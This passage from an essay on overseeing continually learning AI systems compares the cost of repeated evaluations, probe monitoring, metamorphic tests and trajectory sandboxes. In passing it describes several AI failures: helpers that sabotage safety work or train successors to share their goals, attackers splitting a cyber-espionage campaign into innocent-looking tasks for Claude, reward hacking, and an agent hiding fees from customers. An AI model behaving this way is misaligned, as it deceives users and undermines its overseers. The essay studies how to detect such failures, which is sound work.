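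The helper would have to be aligned well enough to try its hardest on work that people can't easily check, and to admit when it had failed. A careless helper that reported finding no problems would give its developers false confidence, and a badly misaligned one could sabotage the work or train successors to share its goals. Better-aligned helpers could also speed up the development of more powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe.

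According to the same essay, a group of aligned models may not form an aligned system. Its example is a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers got Claude to help by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Oversight of a learning system could fail in a similar way if each helper examines only one update. Every update may look harmless, and no helper will see the change that builds up over hundreds of them.

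### Methods and findings that lasted

The history of preference learning supports the argument that methods carry over. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People compared short clips of behaviour, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to score highly on that model. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the same approach to make language models follow instructions, with people comparing written answers. Bai and colleagues then had an AI make some of the comparisons. Chan groups all three as one major family of alignment techniques.

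A reward model that recognises good play in an Atari game is useless for a chatbot, but the procedure for making one carried over to this very different kind of system. Its main weakness, that a system trained on people's approval may learn to fool them, also carried over.

Some findings in deep learning have lasted too. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a network to make errors. This was a year after the image-recognition network AlexNet, which many people regard as the start of modern deep learning. Adversarial examples have remained a problem through the arrival of large-scale pretraining and models that learn a task from a few examples. The main remedy is still to train on such examples, which only partly works. Researchers also found from about 2016 that pretrained networks need less data to learn a new task,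 and this has held as models have become far larger.

These cases suggest that the division between findings and methods is too simple. A general fact about how networks fail can hold for more than a decade, even though the exact rate at which one model fails may change within a week. The tendency of harmless fine-tuning to weaken refusals may be another such lasting fact.

Biology offers an older precedent. The phage group's research on viruses that infect bacteria led to restriction enzymes, which became a foundation of genetic engineering, even though some of the group's colleagues had considered these viruses too simple to teach much about complex organisms. Jacques Monod's research on the bacterium *E. coli* also helped explain how genes are regulated in other forms of life. Such results are more likely to carry over because living things share a common ancestry, and a learning system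 similarly descends directly from the checkpoint it started from.

But the biologists already knew a great deal about the organisms they hoped to understand. Aliens who had never seen a human being and had only *E. coli* to study might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two and navigate by sensing chemicals. Researchers who study today's models to learn about a system after ten years of continual learning are in a similar position, because they have no example of what they are trying to predict.

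### Methods that did not last

A problem can also disappear along with the technology that caused it. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 horses, whose manure covered the streets and attracted flies that spread typhoid. People swept paths across the streets and carted manure to designated blocks. Cars and electric trams then made most of this work irrelevant and brought dangers of their own. Collisions remained a problem but needed new solutions, such as airbags and traffic lights, which have little in common with the ways people controlled runaway horses.

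In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a set of small grid worlds for testing whether reinforcement learning agents behaved safely. They reasoned that an agent that failed these tests would be unlikely to behave safely in more complicated environments. Alignment researchers now mostly study language models, and moving around a grid is not a very informative test of those. However, reward hacking, one of the problems the grid worlds illustrated, is still central to the field.

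Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues give another example in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. In reinforcement learning, a technique called shielding blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule. They observe that shielding requires a mathematical description of the task, and that such a description does not transfer cleanly to a general-purpose model that keeps learning. A designer can describe every unsafe move of a robot in a small maze, but not every way an assistant could mislead a customer.

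By 2018, some machine-learning researchers were questioning whether AI would always go through separate stages of training and release. Continual learning removes that separation, so methods that rely on it are the least likely to carry over. A safety report written once, at release, for example, assumes that the system will stop changing. Preference learning has lasted because it needs only behaviour that someone can compare and a system that can learn from the comparisons. Behavioural tests also assume little about how a system works, while probes require access to its internal activity and labels that are still correct.

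### What repeated evaluation would cost

The remaining condition is that a developer can afford to repeat the method often enough. Chan doubts this but does not estimate the cost of an evaluation. The table uses an assumed cost of $10,000 for one full evaluation of a checkpoint. Its last row uses Chan's scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute.

| What changes | Evaluations a year | Cost a year |
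|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated daily | 365 | $3.65 million |
| One shared model, updated every five hours | 1,752 | $17.5 million |
| 1,000 separately learning copies, updated daily | 365,000 | $3.65 billion |
| 500 company models, updated every minute | 263 million | $2.6 trillion |

A large AI company could easily afford the first two rows, so cost does not rule out full testing of a shared model such as Composer. Time could be a greater obstacle. If an evaluation takes two days, Cursor will have finished nine more rounds of training before the results arrive, unless it delays each release.

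A company could not test every update to thousands of copies that each learn from a different user, but it could test a random sample. Testing 20 of 1,000 copies each day would cost $73 million a year. If 1% of the copies had gone wrong and stayed that way, the company would have an 18% chance of testing at least one of them on any given day and a 95% chance within 15 days. It would then know that a problem existed, but each copy would be tested only once every 50 days on average.

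Another option is to screen every copy with a cheap test and save the full evaluation for those that look suspicious. Shire and Kim's check for probes is an example of such a screen. It estimates how often a probe will raise false alarms after an update, using only the probe's scores on a stored set of harmless prompts. The check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. Rules based on AUC flagged only 2% of the cases with such a change. If a screen of similar accuracy sent a tenth of the 1,000 copies to a full evaluation each day, the cost would fall from $3.65 billion a year to about $365 million, plus the cost of the screening.

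This fault also takes little work to repair. When Shire and Kim reset the probe's threshold using the stored prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to within 4% of its target, with no new labels. A developer would still need fresh examples of harmful behaviour to measure how much of it the probe catches.

Developers can also repair the probe itself without labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and used the results to convert the new model's activity into a form the old probe could read. This fixed all 111 failing cases, although Duan counted a probe as fixed if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried similar conversions, the false-alarm rate often remained well off target, so a developer would also have to reset the threshold.

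Better-designed probes could need fewer repairs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes that compare a model's activity on a new text with its activity on a set of reference texts. After small updates that changed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, these probes lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points of accuracy on average, and none became unusable.

### Chan's candidates

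The probes and classifiers that Chan thinks might still work suit a changing system because they examine each conversation as it happens, instead of predicting months of behaviour from one test. Chan's other main candidate, checking whether a system treats equivalent situations alike, is called metamorphic testing. If f is a change that should make no difference, the rule is:

if the system answers x with y, it should also answer f(x) with y

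Metamorphic tests do not require anyone to know the right answer, so developers do not need new labels when the world or the system's knowledge changes. A tester could ask the broadband agent the same question about costs on behalf of a customer who sounds well informed and one who does not. If the agent mentions the setup fee only to the well-informed customer, it fails. But if it has learned to hide the fee from everyone, it treats both customers alike and passes, so developers also need tests that check whether the answers are honest.

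### Comparing successive checkpoints

Developers can detect smaller changes with an ordinary evaluation if they give the same questions to the old and new versions. Suppose the old version refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new version refuses 940. If each version answered a different set of requests, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point, so the decline could easily be due to chance. If both answered the same requests, the developer could count the answers that changed, perhaps 15 from refusal to harmful answer and five the other way. The typical error would then be only about 0.45 points, and the decline would probably be real. The developer could also examine the 15 new harmful answers.

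*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends testing an agent with memory on one ability before it learns something, straight afterwards, and again after a controlled update. It argues that these tests give stronger evidence than a single score at the end of a long history. It also suggests running a matching agent whose memory is reset, much like testing the broadband agent with and without its notes.

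The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would extend such comparisons to a model's internal workings. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, for example, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This might take less work than trying thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. The group acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist, because current interpretability methods describe a model at one moment rather than how its features change.

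Repeating an old test also cannot detect a problem that nobody thought to test for. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model whose developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and inadvertently made it more likely to talk about goblins. A developer would be unlikely to have a test for that, but would have a better chance of noticing it by reading a random sample of the answers that changed between versions.

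### Testing whole trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing every version of every copy is infeasible. They propose studying trajectories, the paths that a system's abilities and tendencies take as it learns. In their proposed "trajectory elicitation sandbox," evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories before release. Some copies would receive a fixed series of tasks, others would interact with simulated users who react to what the copies do, and others would choose some of their own tasks. Evaluators would periodically pause learning, test each copy, and then let it continue.

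The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, and how easily an attacker could cause it. They would also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would pair a system's state and its next experiences with the behaviour that testers measured later. The monitor could warn that a copy in real use was likely to start behaving badly, in time to intervene.

This approach spreads the cost of testing over every copy of a design. If evaluators simulated 1,000 histories and paused each one 20 times to run a $10,000 evaluation each time, they would spend $200 million on evaluations, plus the cost of the simulations. That is a large sum, but it would not rise with the number of users, and it is much less than the $3.65 billion a year needed to test 1,000 copies daily. They would have to repeat some of the work whenever the developer changed the model or the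 way it learns.

The proposal is mostly untested, and Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles. One is that learning may be chaotic, so that tiny differences between two systems grow until they behave very differently. Suppose such a difference grows by 1% with every update, and testers can measure a system's starting state to within 0.001. If they can tolerate an error of 0.1, their forecasts will be useful for about 460 updates. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would add only about 230 updates.

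A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into and rarely leaves. Every simulated copy might settle into a good one while some real copies fall into a bad one. If 1,000 simulated histories all end well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures among a million copies. Even this limit holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and the memories an agent accumulates over months of real work are difficult to reproduce.

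The design of the system partly determines how serious these obstacles are. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules that shrink differences between copies, and limits that stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. They also suggest circuit breakers that pause learning or undo recent updates when a monitor can no longer predict what the system will do. In the example above, a developer could halt learning after 400 updates, test the system thoroughly, and start a new forecast from the measured result. At Composer's pace, that would mean one full examination about every 12 weeks.
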